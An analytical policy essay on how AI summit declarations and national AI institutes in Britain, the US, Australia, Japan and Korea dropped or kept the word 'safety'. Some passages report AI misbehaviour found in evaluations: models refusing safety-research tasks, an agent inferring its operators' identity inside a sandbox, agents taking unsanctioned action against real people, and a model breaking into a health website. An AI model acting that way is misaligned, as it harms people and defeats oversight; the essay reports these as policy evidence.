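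Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to Dawn. The summit's declaration created no such governance, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times, about once every 90 words. The Bletchley Declaration also imposed no legal duties, but it never uses the word. On the day of Kratsios's remark, the United States signed a separate declaration with India that promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

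Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, told reporters that the American endorsement showed the declaration was "AI-industry approved" and would not meaningfully protect the public. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, thought the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was to have any at all. Both may be right, because a promise to share benchmarks can help engineers without protecting anyone from a company that ignores it.

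The speeches in Delhi had little effect on the wording. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that its secretariat circulated on 10 February, already contains the final text of the section on secure AI. The draft differs from the final declaration mainly in grammar and in lacking the list of signatories. However, it had already been revised, so diplomats may have removed stronger language on safety before that date.

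Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. CEPA calls it the "2027 AI Impact Summit", which would keep the title of India's summit and leave out "safety" again.

### How hosts and members affect the wording

A summit's host government has the most influence over its text. Britain wanted to discuss frontier risks in 2023, and the Bletchley text refers to them repeatedly. India wanted cheaper computing and wider adoption, the main subjects of the Delhi text. Canada's G7 presidency produced a roadmap for small businesses. If every host chooses a subject that suits it, the five texts show the preferences of five governments rather than a change of mind among all the signatories.

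A larger membership also affects the wording. In Seoul, eleven signatories agreed on a call for more safety institutes, and most of them had or were planning one. The 89 endorsers in Delhi included Russia, Iran, Cuba, the United States and dozens of countries with no frontier AI company, and a text that all of them can accept is likely to be vague. Many of the poorer countries may also have cared more about access to AI than about the behaviour of models that only a few foreign companies can build.

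Neither effect explains everything. China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which uses "risk" 18 times, so a diverse group of governments can agree on such language when the host wants it. The G7 is a useful comparison because its membership stays the same each year. Its leaders and ministers wrote about risks a good deal in 2023 and 2024, by Kraus's account, and very little in June 2025. This drop is better evidence than the fall between Bletchley and Delhi of a real change in what these governments were willing to say together, although the G7's host also changes each year.

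### The G7 in June 2026

At the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a working lunch. Its theme was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). This put the word "safe" back on the agenda of a leaders' meeting.

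Counting words without checking their context would give misleading results for the main economic text from that summit. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), "safety" appears only in "social safety nets" and "safe" only in a passage about ships in the Strait of Hormuz. "Risk" appears nine times, but eight of these uses concern matters such as trade imbalances and quantum technology. In the only paragraph on AI, the leaders asked finance ministers and central banks to discuss its "opportunities and potential risks", and a group of cyber experts to share more information about frontier models.

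That paragraph was short but more specific about frontier AI than anything in the 2025 statement. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* connects it to fears that criminals could use Anthropic's Mythos model, which is good at finding flaws in software, to attack the systems it is meant to protect. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, found that digital matters made up a smaller share of the commitments in Evian than in 2025 but thought the commitments themselves had more substance. He quotes the leaders' agreement on "impartial evaluations" of AI models and common standards for assessing them. This wording is not in the economic statement, so a count of that text alone would miss it. The leaders did not call impartial evaluation safety, though it is close to what the British and American institutes were founded to do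 in 2023.

### Studies of how officials and executives use the words

Researchers have tried to get past simple counts by looking at which words appear near one another. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, collected official policy documents on AI from the United States, the European Union and China, dated 2023 to 2025. The collection included the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They moved a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which terms fell inside it together. They then scored each pair of terms with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

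$$\mathrm{NPMI}(x,y) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\ln p(x,y)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of windows that contain the term $x$, and $p(x,y)$ is the share that contain both $x$ and $y$. The score is 0 if the two terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they never appear apart.

In the European documents, the term most closely tied to "safety" was "health", with a score of 0.52. In the American ones it was "robustness" (0.38), followed by "reliability" (0.34). In the Chinese ones, which use a single word for both safety and security, it was "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang concluded that the three governments use the same words to mean different things. In their view, Europeans treat AI as a product that needs a certificate and Americans treat it as a system that engineers can improve, while Chinese officials treat it as infrastructure that must not disturb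 social order.

The European result is based on plenty of data. "Health" and "safety" share 715 windows, perhaps partly because the AI Act repeats the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights". The American result is much weaker. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows, 14 of which also contain "safety", and "reliability" also appears in 15. If the window moves one word at a time, each word in a text falls inside 15 successive windows, so a single use of a word would produce a total of 15. The claim that American officials think of safety as an engineering property may therefore rest on one passage in one document.

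The study also can't show whether the meaning of "safety" changed when the institutes were renamed, because Guo and Zhang combined all the documents from each place into one network. The American documents included Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Guo and Zhang recommend a study over a longer period and warn that policy texts may differ from what officials do in practice.

Their general argument is still relevant to the summit texts. If Americans, Europeans and Chinese meant different things by "safety" when they all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the word hid some of their disagreement, and removing it mattered less than one might infer from the counts. But the declaration's descriptions of particular dangers disappeared along with the word. The signatories had described intentional misuse and systems that depart from human intent, among other dangers, and had singled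 out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of concern.

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) examined 14 texts that leaders of AI companies published between 2017 and 2025, looking for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He labelled sentences according to whether they supported or challenged that belief, including how the writers responded to concerns about AI, and combined the labels into a score $P$ for support and a score $A$ for opposition. A text's adherence to the belief is $P - A$, and its balance is the smaller score as a percentage of the larger one. For example, a text with $P = 40$ and $A = 10$ would have an adherence of 30 and a balance of 25 per cent, making it fairly one-sided.

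He found that the executives' views varied widely. After ChatGPT launched in late 2022, their views became more polarised, and support for the belief generally increased. He also found that executives commonly acknowledged a risk only to introduce a proposal for more technology. A word count would register such a passage as concern about risk, although its purpose is to sell a solution.

Fourteen texts are a small sample, and one researcher chose the categories and interpreted the sentences. Pérez-Urbina described his scores as rough guides for closer reading and made no claims about effects on audiences. Company leaders also don't write government declarations, though they attend the summits where governments agree on them. The study is most useful here as a warning that writers can use the word "risk" to recommend accepting more of it. Kraus gives a government example from 2025, when NATO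 officials explaining a plan to adopt new technology faster wrote that some "acquisition and procedural risks" must be part of innovation.

### Securitisation and the word "security"

Guo and Zhang define securitisation as persuading others that an issue threatens survival and calls for extraordinary measures, so it does not require the word "security". By this definition, the warning of "catastrophic" harm at Bletchley was a move towards securitisation, even though the governments called the subject safety. But they agreed mainly to share research and support testing, which fell well short of extraordinary measures.

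The signatories in Delhi used the word "security" but treated it as an ordinary quality of a good product, which companies could be trusted to provide voluntarily. The increased use of "secure" and "security" since Bletchley is therefore poor evidence that governments as a group have begun to treat AI as an emergency.

The clearest example of securitisation in this period was a government order, which would not show up in a count of words in summit texts. On 12 June 2026, days before the Evian summit, the Trump administration told Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chan reports that the administration cited a national security concern without specifying it. The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and Anthropic had to suspend the models for all its customers to comply.

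The order had both features of securitisation, since it was an exceptional measure and there was secrecy about the reason for it. It also went much further than anything governments had agreed to do in the name of safety. Other G7 members reacted mainly to their dependence on American companies. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI", and the leaders spent part of the summit discussing a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the restricted models.

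## What the British and American bodies did after their renaming

Staff at the American centre seem to have run their own tests only days before the Commerce Department's June 2026 order, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, those tests had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among officials and business leaders who had influence with the president. The British institute has no authority over American export controls, but that summer Anthropic and OpenAI credited it with finding flaws in their models.

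The table below compares the two bodies on the points where a demotion would show.

| Measure | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year (its own figure since the renaming) | $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026; about $15 million in 2026 with a loan |
| Staff | 23 technical researchers (early 2024); more than three times the American total (July 2026) | Less than a third of the British total (July 2026) |
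| Leadership | Interim director from September 2025 | Two directors left between April and July 2026; acting director since then |
| Companies with agreements | Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Google DeepMind (by the end of 2025), later Microsoft | Anthropic and OpenAI (August 2024); Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (May 2026) |
| Tests | More than 30 models in the two years from November 2023 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
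| Public assessments of models | Trends across two years of tests; Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026); Kimi K3, with the American centre (July 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (spring 2026); GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 (July 2026); none on NIST's news list after that by mid-November |

The two test counts are not comparable because one is the number of models tested and the other is the number of evaluations, and a body can evaluate the same model several times.

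### Money and staff

Reporters disagree about how much larger the British budget is. In July 2026 Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times the American centre's funding, while the Associated Press had implied eight times in November. The estimates differ because Transformer counted about $15 million in American funding for 2026, consisting of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology. The Associated Press counted only the money from Congress.

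The two outlets roughly agree about Britain's budget, since six times $15 million is $90 million and eight times $10 million is $80 million. The institute's own figure of £66 million is between the two, at about $86 million if a pound is worth $1.30. The sixfold ratio is the better guide to what each body could spend in 2026. The eightfold ratio compares their regular budgets, leaving out the temporary loan.

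Neither ratio shows that the American centre's funding fell when "safety" was removed from its name. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years. Congress was therefore already giving it this amount under Biden, when its name still included "safety". With the loan, the centre had more to spend in 2026 than before.

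But its duties grew faster. Lutnick added assessing foreign competition in 2025, and models have become harder to test. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to establish the centre in law, told a hearing in July 2026 that it would eventually need close to $100 million a year. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", since it has to recruit people who could earn far more in private companies.

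The House science committee had unanimously approved Obernolte's bill the month before, with $20 million a year for the centre. FedScoop reported that he proposed raising this to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer's sources gave a procedural reason, which could also be true, that House rules barred the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum, so the low budget is poor evidence that politicians in either party wanted the centre to fail.

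The British body had more than three times as many staff as the American centre, according to Transformer, which offers the best available comparison. The Associated Press called the American centre "tiny" and said people had been leaving. But Transformer reported that it still had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Christiano was the centre's head of AI safety in July 2026, more than a year after the renaming.

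### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. The Associated Press wrote that he was fired, while *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, said the White House abruptly asked him to resign. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials acted after they realised this. Some officials told the Journal that the cause was the administration's feud with the company. None of these accounts suggests that anyone objected to Burns because he cared about safety, though his removal showed how little protection the post had.

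His successor, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said that Fall's appointment had been interim from the outset (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). This explanation makes the resignation look less like a crisis, although the department had an obvious interest in giving it. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and was already assessing candidates for the permanent post. In early November the centre still had no permanent director.

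The British institute also had an interim director. The government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, to the job in September 2025, so an acting head is not much of a sign of decline by itself. Choosing someone from an intelligence agency fits the word "security" in the institute's name, and critics who worried about a turn towards defence might well point to it.

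### Access to models before their release

The two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release and announced this in December 2024, when both still had "safety" in their names. Both kept their access to unreleased models after they were renamed.

In May 2026 the American centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often provide versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers can measure capabilities that safeguards would otherwise block. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

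The count is a running total that includes tests of models already on the market. It shows that the centre was busy, but NIST did not break it down by year, so readers cannot tell from it whether testing sped up or slowed down after June 2025.

White House officials soon had the centre take the announcement off the department's website while they completed an executive order on AI, according to Hindustan Times. The removal did not by itself cancel any agreement, and two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that its tests of frontier models were continuing. Microsoft described its new work with both the American and British bodies in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

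Trump signed the order in June, asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finished the detailed rules by the beginning of August but kept them confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did say his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The government may therefore have gained access to more models in 2026 while the public learned less about them.

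It is less certain how much of this access belongs to the centre. Some officials complained to the Journal that Trump had directed a new group to do work the centre was already doing.

British access also depends on agreements with companies. In a review of its work in 2025, the AI Security Institute said the British government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all included commitments to work with it. The Institute had also started a research partnership with Google DeepMind, with shared access to data.

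### Safety research at the "security" institute

On 11 March 2025, less than four weeks after Kyle announced the new name, the British AI Security Institute published its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. In April it announced 20 winners of what it still called "Systemic Safety" grants. The proposals for these projects must have been well under way before the renaming, so they are better evidence that officials let existing work finish than of what they would choose to start.

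The partnership with Google DeepMind is more informative because it began later in the year. At least three of its subjects don't involve a hostile attacker. One is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers, in the hope of catching bad intentions or errors. Another is "socio-affective alignment", which concerns how models affect their users' feelings and relationships. The third is a planned study of AI's effect on the economy.

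The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI's first public overview of its results, drew on two years of testing in areas the institute considered critical to "national security and public safety". According to MLex's summary of the findings, models had improved rapidly at both attacking and defending computer systems, and they far surpassed experts with PhDs in some aspects of chemistry and biology. Testers could still get past the safeguards of every model, but it took them 40 times longer than before. Models were also becoming more capable of evading human control.

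The finding on safeguards is good news for companies, unlike the finding on control. An institute that had narrowed its work to crime and cyber-attacks would have had little reason to measure control.

Some of the institute's research in 2026 examined how models behave when nobody is attacking them. In a case study dated 1 April, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the institute tested whether four models would sabotage research on AI safety. According to a summary by Nexairi Mentis, they found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety-related tasks, giving reasons such as concern about the direction of the research. The models also could not reliably distinguish the test from real use, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. These details are second-hand and deserve some caution,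 but the study is plainly about alignment.

In another experiment, the institute ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sealed-off part of its research platform. UK AISI reported that, despite the researchers' initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. In an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview dated 13 April 2026, the institute found continued improvement in the model's cyber capabilities.

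A cyber test that went wrong later in the year shows how hard it is to separate the two subjects. The AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine evaluation. No attacker had told the agents to do this, so the institute had found a loss-of-control problem while measuring a security risk. It changed its testing procedures and, as MLex reported in August, began examining the incident as a matter of alignment as well as cybersecurity.

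The British institute's decision to publish the report also suggests that it is free to publish, since the incident was embarrassing. However, it keeps the details of its work on dangerous science secret and has not resumed testing models for bias. The £66 million total does not show how much money goes to alignment and how much to work on cyber-attacks or crime, and a small team could produce a steady flow of alignment papers.

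### What the American centre stopped publishing

In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed his order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the American centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the order. Hindustan Times attributed this to people familiar with the matter, who said the centre was still evaluating models internally. In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre had "stopped publishing research".

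Both accounts look too simple, because the centre published two assessments on its website in July. It completed its study of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The text includes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so officials were still editing it that day and are unlikely to have published it by accident. Six days later the centre and the British institute released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and updated it on 12 August.

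Both July reports are substantial pieces of work. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff compared the model with American ones on mathematics, science, software and cyber tasks. To combine the results, they used a method in which a lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves a task with probability $p$, a model that scores $\Delta$ points higher solves it with probability $p'$, where

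$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = 10^{\Delta/400}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For example, if the weaker model succeeds half the time, a model 400 points ahead has odds of ten to one and succeeds about 91 per cent of the time. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was roughly six months older. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent.

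Staff also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. It refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to work on developing attacks when staff didn't say the purpose was harmful. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, but it resisted hijacking attempts better than other Chinese models with freely downloadable weights. The report included this favorable result, so it was probably not meant only to discredit a rival.

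For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two bodies gave the model access to a simulated company network and told it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. The network had no active defenders, so these results probably overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company.

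Both reports include American models only for comparison. As of mid-November, all the 2026 model assessments on NIST's list of AI news were of Chinese models, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro from before the reported halt. The list had nothing on Astra, although OpenAI had submitted it for government review. In December 2024, by contrast, the two institutes published a joint test of an OpenAI model.

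Several explanations could reconcile the halt with the July reports. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, since the White House wanted the centre to track competition with China. They may have meant the instruction to cover only American models or only tests done under the new order. Or they may have let the centre finish reports it was already preparing. This last explanation fits Kimi K3 less well, because Moonshot released it on 16 July, a month after the reported instruction.

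The dates after July fit fairly well with the Associated Press's report that members of Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports on AI systems had stopped. NIST's list showed no later model assessments by mid-November, and on 24 November the newest item on the centre's own page was still the one on GLM-5.2.

The centre did not stop publishing research altogether. On 16 October it issued guidance on control incidents with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says that the centre drew on its experience of testing frontier models to help write the guidance. In November it asked for comments on its draft about measuring uplift. The same month, after a workshop with over 400 participants,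 NIST published a plan for more guidance on harm from AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says that the new guidance will cover malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks.

The centre kept publishing advice on how to test models and respond to accidents, but it apparently stopped publishing the results of its own tests of particular models. The advice may be more useful than the results to a company's engineers, but a member of Congress would need the results to judge whether a new American model is dangerous.

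### Influence, and who the centre answers to

Transformer argued that the centre had been "sidelined" but was not under threat. Officials briefed Fall on the technical capabilities of the Anthropic model, and he met with the company, but others made the decisions. The centre was also only peripherally involved when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In a June national security memo, the White House listed security officials in a section on AI threats but not the centre, according to Hindustan Times.

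Transformer found that the British institute had more influence across government. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable mention several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American centre found.

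This last comparison is suggestive, but it may be unfair to the American centre. Companies decide what to put in those documents, and the centre can test in classified settings, so its most important findings might never appear there. Outsiders also can't easily see influence inside a government. But Transformer's description of the Anthropic decision does not depend on the companies' documents, and it supports the same conclusion.

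The Associated Press relied on two former officials for its report on the centre's informal link to the White House. They wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff. The AP did not identify the office involved, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. The report may be hard to confirm because an informal request leaves little trace, but it is consistent with the White House's earlier instructions about the website and the assessments.

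The critics particularly feared that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that would hurt the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, saw a broader effort to treat model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He thought this would overshadow consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

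Those who expect the centre to benefit can point out that a small office in a standards agency has little hope of affecting White House decisions. The British case partly supports this view, because Leung's second job probably helps the institute get the government's attention. However, the British institute also publishes many of its results, so outsiders can compare them with what ministers did. If the American centre reports privately to the White House and publishes no assessments, outsiders cannot tell whether officials ignored its findings or changed them.

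The centre had some support in the industry. OpenAI wanted the government to give the centre more resources and responsibilities, and told officials that it should keep its powers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow innovation. Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted security to count for more in the evaluation of models. By the Journal's account, the people who restricted the centre's publications were those most worried about dangerous models. One would expect the opposite if the administration had simply lost interest in the danger.

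Supporters of Obernolte's bill want to protect the centre by establishing it in law, because an administration can now change its duties or close it without Congress's approval. The bill would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War, on the grounds that the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with finding faults in American products. A move to the Department of War might resolve that conflict but would be unlikely to make the centre more open.

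### How much two cases can support

Both bodies dropped "safety" from their names, but they fared very differently afterwards. The British one continued its safety research and published a good deal of it. The American one kept its budget and continued its tests, but it said far less publicly about particular models and seems to have lost much of its influence over decisions.

The difference in names may have mattered, however. "Security" may have helped the British institute win allies in the intelligence agencies and the Cabinet Office, whereas "standards and innovation" suggested a technical office that serves industry. But national security was also the main purpose of the American centre's tests, and this did not protect it. Officials in charge of security told it to stop publishing.

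The two countries also differ in ways unrelated to the names. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so a damaging test result can affect American exports, share prices and the competition with China. British ministers risk much less by letting their institute criticise the same models. The American institute also had little money from the start, so the gap in resources predates both new names. Two cases are too few to separate these influences from the effect of the names.

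The timing is another reason to doubt that the names mattered much. Lutnick renamed the American institute in June 2025, but the removal of Burns, the halt to assessments and the reported link to the White House all came between April and November 2026. By then Anthropic had built models capable of serious cyber-attacks, and the administration had fallen out with the company. These events explain the centre's troubles better than the renaming does, although the same distrust of "safety" may have made it easier for officials to push the centre aside when the argument over Mythos began.

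## Where other governments kept or dropped the word

Several governments set up institutes like the British and American ones while those two still had "safety" in their names. At least four of the six institutes in the table below still had the word in their names in the second half of 2026. Australia founded its institute after Britain and the United States had dropped the word.

| Country | Name | Founded or announced | Latest evidence of the name | Main work |
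|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | July 2026 | Evaluation methods, guides and standards |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | 2024 | July 2026 | Testing methods, including joint tests in several languages |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | November 2024 | Research on the risks of advanced AI |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | November 2026 | Evaluation, policy research and national security risks |
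| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | January 2025 | Safe and ethical use of AI, based on Indian data |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | November 2025 | November 2026 | Monitoring and testing AI, and advising regulators |

The evidence for Canada and India dates from when their institutes began, so either institute may have changed its name since. India's minister for electronics and information technology announced the country's institute on 30 January 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. A year later India hosted the Delhi summit, whose declaration does not mention safety. A government may therefore use the word at home but leave it out of a text that dozens of other governments have to accept.

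### Australia's new institute

Australian ministers planned to announce their AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, nine months after Britain renamed its institute and almost six months after the United States did the same. The date comes from internal briefings, released under freedom of information law, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026). Officials wrote that the announcement would reaffirm the commitments Australia had made at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. They evidently did not think the word "safety" had become embarrassing to use with allies.

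Australia's ministers promised more than their AI Safety Institute could deliver. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton said it would be able to ensure that companies complied with Australian law, including standards of fairness and transparency. By February 2026 the department was telling ministers that the institute was "not a compliance or enforcement body" and had no statutory powers. It would be a branch of the department, with A$29.8 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. If an Australian dollar is worth 65 US cents, that is roughly half of what Congress gives the American centre.

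Australia adopted the language of safety but postponed its main proposal for regulating AI a week after the planned announcement. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, reported that the government had paused work on ten mandatory guardrails proposed by a former industry minister, a pause that business wanted.

On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safeguards and a new AI safety regulator, reversing the Australian government's position on binding rules. That June, a prototype OpenAI model had broken into a section of an Australian health statistics website that held private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

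The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties. Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents quickly and publish "safety and security frameworks". The regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties, and the institute would supply technical expertise. The government had not yet published a draft law or decided which models it would cover.

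A government review of the break-in also recommended considering compulsory "AI safety reporting" on misaligned behaviour and on cyber incidents caused by AI agents. Australian and British officials were therefore responding to the same sort of problem, agents that act outside their limits, but described it differently. The British minister proposed to address it through a cyber security bill, while the Australians called it a matter of both safety and security. Australian policy changed much more because of the incident than because of the institute's name, since the institute had the same name when the government shelved the guardrails.

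### Japan and South Korea

Japan uses "AI safety" in a wider sense than Britain or the United States. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines it as a state in which safety in the ordinary sense, fairness, privacy, security and transparency are all maintained. The definition treats security, which covers weaknesses in AI systems and attacks from outside, as one part of safety, and it includes fairness, which British ministers ruled out.

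Twelve ministries and agencies oversee Japan's institute, including the defence ministry, the police and the National Security Secretariat, according to a presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). A body can evidently have close links to the security services without "security" in its name, which weakens the argument that the British renaming by itself moved Britain's institute towards defence.

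The same presentation hints that Japan's government may also be using the word somewhat less. In its summary of the government's 2024 innovation strategy, one of the three headings on AI is "Ensuring AI safety and security". The headings it lists for 2025 refer to "risk management" and "responsible use", but not "safety". These are short English summaries of longer Japanese documents, so the difference could come from the translation or the choice of headings.

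Japan, by contrast, plans to expand its institute, which had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026. A government plan from December 2025 called for about twice as many. The institute estimated that its British counterpart had around 200 staff and the American one around 60. It still called the American centre "U.S. AISI (CAISI)" nine months after Lutnick changed the name.

South Korea has written the word "safety" into law. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and the act took effect in January 2026, according to the OECD's entry on the *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the text published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), Article 12 is titled "AI Safety Institute" and Article 32 is titled "Obligation to ensure AI safety". Both titles remained after lawmakers amended the act in October 2025 and January 2026.

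Korean officials described the act's safety obligations for frontier AI as the first of their kind in the world. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, said his ministry was not boasting but was starting from "the most basic level of global consensus" (Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Since he defended the law by appealing to global consensus, he probably did not think other governments were abandoning the subject.

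The Korean institute's name may also have lasted because of its legal basis. Peter Kyle and Howard Lutnick could each rename an institute by announcement because no statute had established it, but a Korean minister would have to ask parliament to change Article 12. The survival of the Korean name is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than Australia's decision to adopt it.

Keeping "safety" in an institute's name also does not guarantee it resources. The Korean safety institute is far less well equipped to study safety than the British security institute. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) reported in September that only six people at the Korean institute carried out technical evaluations, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. The comparison may be unfair to South Korea, because the Japanese institute estimates the entire British staff at 200, so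 the British figure may include people who do not carry out evaluations. But Edaily found that South Korea was well behind Britain, the United States and Japan in budget and computing power too.

The Korea AI Safety Institute also works on subjects similar to those of its renamed partners. According to its *Organization* page, one section is responsible for responding to AI risks in national security. In 2025 its director, Kim Myuhng-joo, told MLex that the leading institutes had been moving towards the security risks of malicious use and away from "hypothetical threats" from the underlying models. This narrowing, as he described it, included institutes that had kept the word "safety" in their names.

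In November 2026, Kim Myung-joo, director of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, said that the risks of AI were only beginning and that people who had never used it could become victims (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). He wanted a safety system whose benefits ordinary people would notice and a place where they could raise new concerns.

### The international network's new name

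The institutes' joint network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. Representatives of its ten members met in San Diego on 4 and 5 December and agreed to replace "International Network of AI Safety Institutes" with "International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the British institute's statement to 8 December, but the government's own page is dated 9 December.

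The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the network's name change to its "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. It did not name any priority the members had given up. It used "safety" only in the network's old name and promoted the work mainly as a way to build public trust and so encourage AI adoption. Britain became the network's coordinator at the same meeting.

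Britain seems to have led the push for the new name. Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*, reported that it followed "UK-led calls" to abandon the old one. Kim Myuhng-joo told Yoo that the network had to realign its priorities because AI had changed so much in a year. He also said his agency was preparing a "national AI safety ecosystem master plan". He could accept the network's new name because it did not require him to drop the word "safety" in South Korea.

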